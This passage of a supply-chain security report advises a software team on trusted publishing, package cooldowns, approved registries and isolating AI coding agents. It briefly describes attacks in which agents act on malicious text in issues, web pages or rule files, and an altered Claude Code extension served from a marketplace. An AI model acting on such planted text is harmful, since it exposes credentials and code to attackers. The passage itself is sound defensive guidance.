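Moving the publishing rights leaves the chance of a compromise at 0.14 but cuts the expected loss by four-fifths. The containers save the same amount in this example by preventing compromises. The team should move the publishing rights first, because that saving does not depend on the guess of 80% and also applies when the attacker gets in through a malicious package or extension.

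The team can replace its tokens with trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release only from a build process that the maintainers have named. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) explains that the build receives a short-lived credential for that one job, so nobody has to store a token. The TanStack attacker extracted a publishing token while a build was running, so GitHub's claim that these credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused" is too strong as a general promise about builds. A short-lived credential still protects the laptop, because there is no longer a token there to steal.

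Old tokens may remain after the switch. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) says that some maintainers had kept a long-lived token for releases that trusted publishing could not yet handle. A package can now have several configurations, such as one for stable releases and one for test versions, so the team has less reason to keep such tokens and should revoke them. If even one remains on a laptop, the calculation above no longer holds.

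The build system then becomes the more valuable target. Moving the rights saves 28 staff-days a year, and a malicious release costs 1,000, so the move would do more harm than good if it added more than about a 3% yearly chance of a malicious release through the build system. As with TanStack, several of the malicious releases that AWS lists had valid proof of origin. To keep the added risk low, the team should:

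- let only reviewed code on a protected branch start a release;
- keep strangers' pull requests away from the release process and its stored files;
- require a second person to approve changes to the build instructions.

CISA's *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories* (2026) also recommends auditing those build instructions for suspicious changes, especially changes from automated accounts.

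InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) explains that with staged publishing, the build uploads a new version to a queue, and a maintainer must pass a two-factor check before anyone can install it. A thief with a stolen token may be able to put a version in the queue but cannot release it. npm now also finishes a malware scan before a maintainer can approve. However, an urgent fix at night has to wait for a maintainer. Maintainers may also approve releases without checking them, but a team has far fewer releases to approve than agent requests, so it can reasonably expect maintainers to check each one against the list of planned releases.

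### A waiting period for new packages

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes a package manager ignore versions newer than a set age. If someone discovers a malicious version and removes it during that time, the team never installs it. A cooldown reduces exposure to newly published packages but doesn't stop attacks through web pages, issues or rule files.

Official advice on how long to wait varies widely, even within one agency. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (April 2026) recommends seven days, while its May alert on Nx Console recommends at least three hours. Neither alert supports its figure with measurements. ENISA lists a wait as optional and uses seven days in its example. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a three-day default in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates. Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC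 configuration* notes that version 11 of pnpm, an alternative to npm's own package manager, waits one day by default.

| Source or tool | Wait | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, April 2026 | 7 days | Recommended to organisations using Axios |
| CISA, May 2026 | At least 3 hours | Recommended for package registries in general |
| ENISA, March 2026 | 7 days | Optional example |
| Dependabot, from July 2026 | 3 days | Default |
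| pnpm 11 | 1 day | Default |

The evidence for waiting comes from looking back at known attacks. AWS found that a one-day wait would have blocked every attack on a list it compiled. GitHub reviewed 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026 and concluded that a wait could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* reaches the same conclusion about axios for a wait of a week, or at least a day.

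These reviews probably overstate the benefit, because they can include only attacks that somebody noticed. If F(w) is the share of malicious releases that someone removes within a wait of length w, the team would still be exposed to the remaining share:

remaining exposure = 1 − F(w)

On AWS's list, F(1 day) = 1. F is unknown for malicious packages as a whole, and the function-color campaign lasted about two years, far longer than any practical wait. Attackers can also change published software without adding a new version. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* distinguishes the compromise of the security scanner Trivy from the axios case because the Trivy attacker used forced changes, which can overwrite what a project has already published.

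Nobody appears to have measured how a waiting period affects the projects that use one. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects before the three-day default began and found that 135 had adopted a waiting period. Of the projects that set a general delay, 64.3% chose seven days. But warnings from automated checking tools prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, so the popularity of seven days may reflect the tools' suggestions more than the developers' judgement. The researchers describe their work as a basis for future studies of effectiveness.

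A three-day wait is reasonable for this team. It is much longer than the few hours the malicious axios versions were available, and it spans a weekend, when fewer people may be checking new releases. A seven-day wait might avoid some malicious releases that take longer to discover, but it would delay updates by another four days.

Waiting does the most harm when the release is a security fix. If the team needs 12 urgent fixes a year, a seven-day wait without exceptions leaves known flaws open for up to 84 extra days in total, compared with 36 for a three-day wait. GitHub's Dependabot avoids this by letting security updates through immediately. The team should make the same exception, but only when a published security advisory names the fix. Otherwise, an attacker could bypass the wait by describing a malicious release as urgent.

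The setting also has to work, unlike the waiting rule that the Nx contributor's package manager ignored. Willison (2026) lists when the main tools added support, from September 2025 for pnpm and Yarn to February 2026 for npm. The team can test the rule by trying to install a harmless package it published an hour earlier. An agent can edit a project's settings, so a company registry that holds back new versions is safer than a rule in each project folder.

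### Approved registries, extensions and install scripts

A company registry is a server that supplies packages to the team from a list of approved sources. ENISA recommends one, and ITPro's *NCSC urges organizations to shore up supply chain security practices* reports similar advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The registry can block a package with an invented or misspelled name, even when an agent tries to install it without asking. Someone has to maintain the list, and developers who wait days for approval may look for ways around the registry.

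Such a registry keeps copies of packages that the public registry has removed, which ENISA counts as an advantage. But it can also keep a malicious version available after npm has deleted it. CISA therefore recommends searching these registries for affected versions after an attack, and the team should assign someone to do this.

Extensions, skills and MCP servers need an approved list too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approving particular versions of tools and checking them regularly. Approving an extension by name alone is not enough, because Cursor's marketplace served an altered copy of the official Claude Code extension. Automatic updates can also replace an approved version, as CISA notes in the case of the malicious Nx Console release. The team can turn off automatic updates for extensions and release new versions itself after the same three-day wait,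 but it then has to watch for security fixes to those extensions.

CISA's April alert also recommends disabling the scripts that packages run during installation. ENISA warns that this can break some packages and considers it better suited to high-security environments. npm now blocks these scripts by default and lets developers approve the ones they need, which reduces the disruption. The University of Cambridge's *How to configure and use package managers securely* also recommends disabling them, but notes that a malicious package can still act when the program runs.

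Disabling install scripts may also make EDR more useful. CISA advises watching for unexpected programs that start during an npm installation, and these should stand out more when most scripts are disabled.

### Separate environments for strangers' repositories

Developers in this team often have to run code from strangers, for example to reproduce a reported bug. They can do this in a container or on a spare machine with no publishing rights, cloud keys or personal login sessions. The agencies' guidance on agents recommends this kind of separation, along with the minimum permissions for each task and credentials that expire when the job is done. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Securing the Software Supply Chain and Development Workflows* also urges strict control of internal development environments.

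Setting up an environment takes time, so a developer in a hurry may open the repository on the laptop instead. The team can reduce this risk by providing one prepared environment that starts quickly. The team also needs monitoring inside that environment.

If an agent reads the team's own repository issues on a laptop with full access, containers would not protect the team from malicious text in them. The agent that sorts issues should also run in a separate environment, with permission to label issues but not to change code. It can pass any proposed fix to a developer, who should review it as they would a stranger's pull request.

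### When to reopen the model

A yearly review would miss most of the changes that matter. The team should reopen the model when one of these events affects an entry in the table:

- **A new channel.** Someone connects an MCP server that reads customer emails, or an agent starts to process new issues automatically. The team then updates the list of what agents read and the estimate of exposure.
- **A changed default.** An agent update reduces approval prompts or changes network access. Changes can also help the team. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announces that, from around January 2027, npm tokens that bypass the two-factor check will no longer be able to publish directly. That would reduce the harm from any old token the team had overlooked.
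- **A new class of credential.** The company gives agents their own accounts, or developers start to store keys for another cloud service. The team adds these to the assets and checks who can use them, for how long and from where.

A failed test or a real incident should also prompt a review. If 15 of the 20 developers who see approval requests refuse the suspicious test command, the team can replace the 86% figure with 25% for that group, though 20 people are too few for a precise estimate. If the package manager installs the hour-old test package, the team should assume it has no waiting period until someone fixes it.
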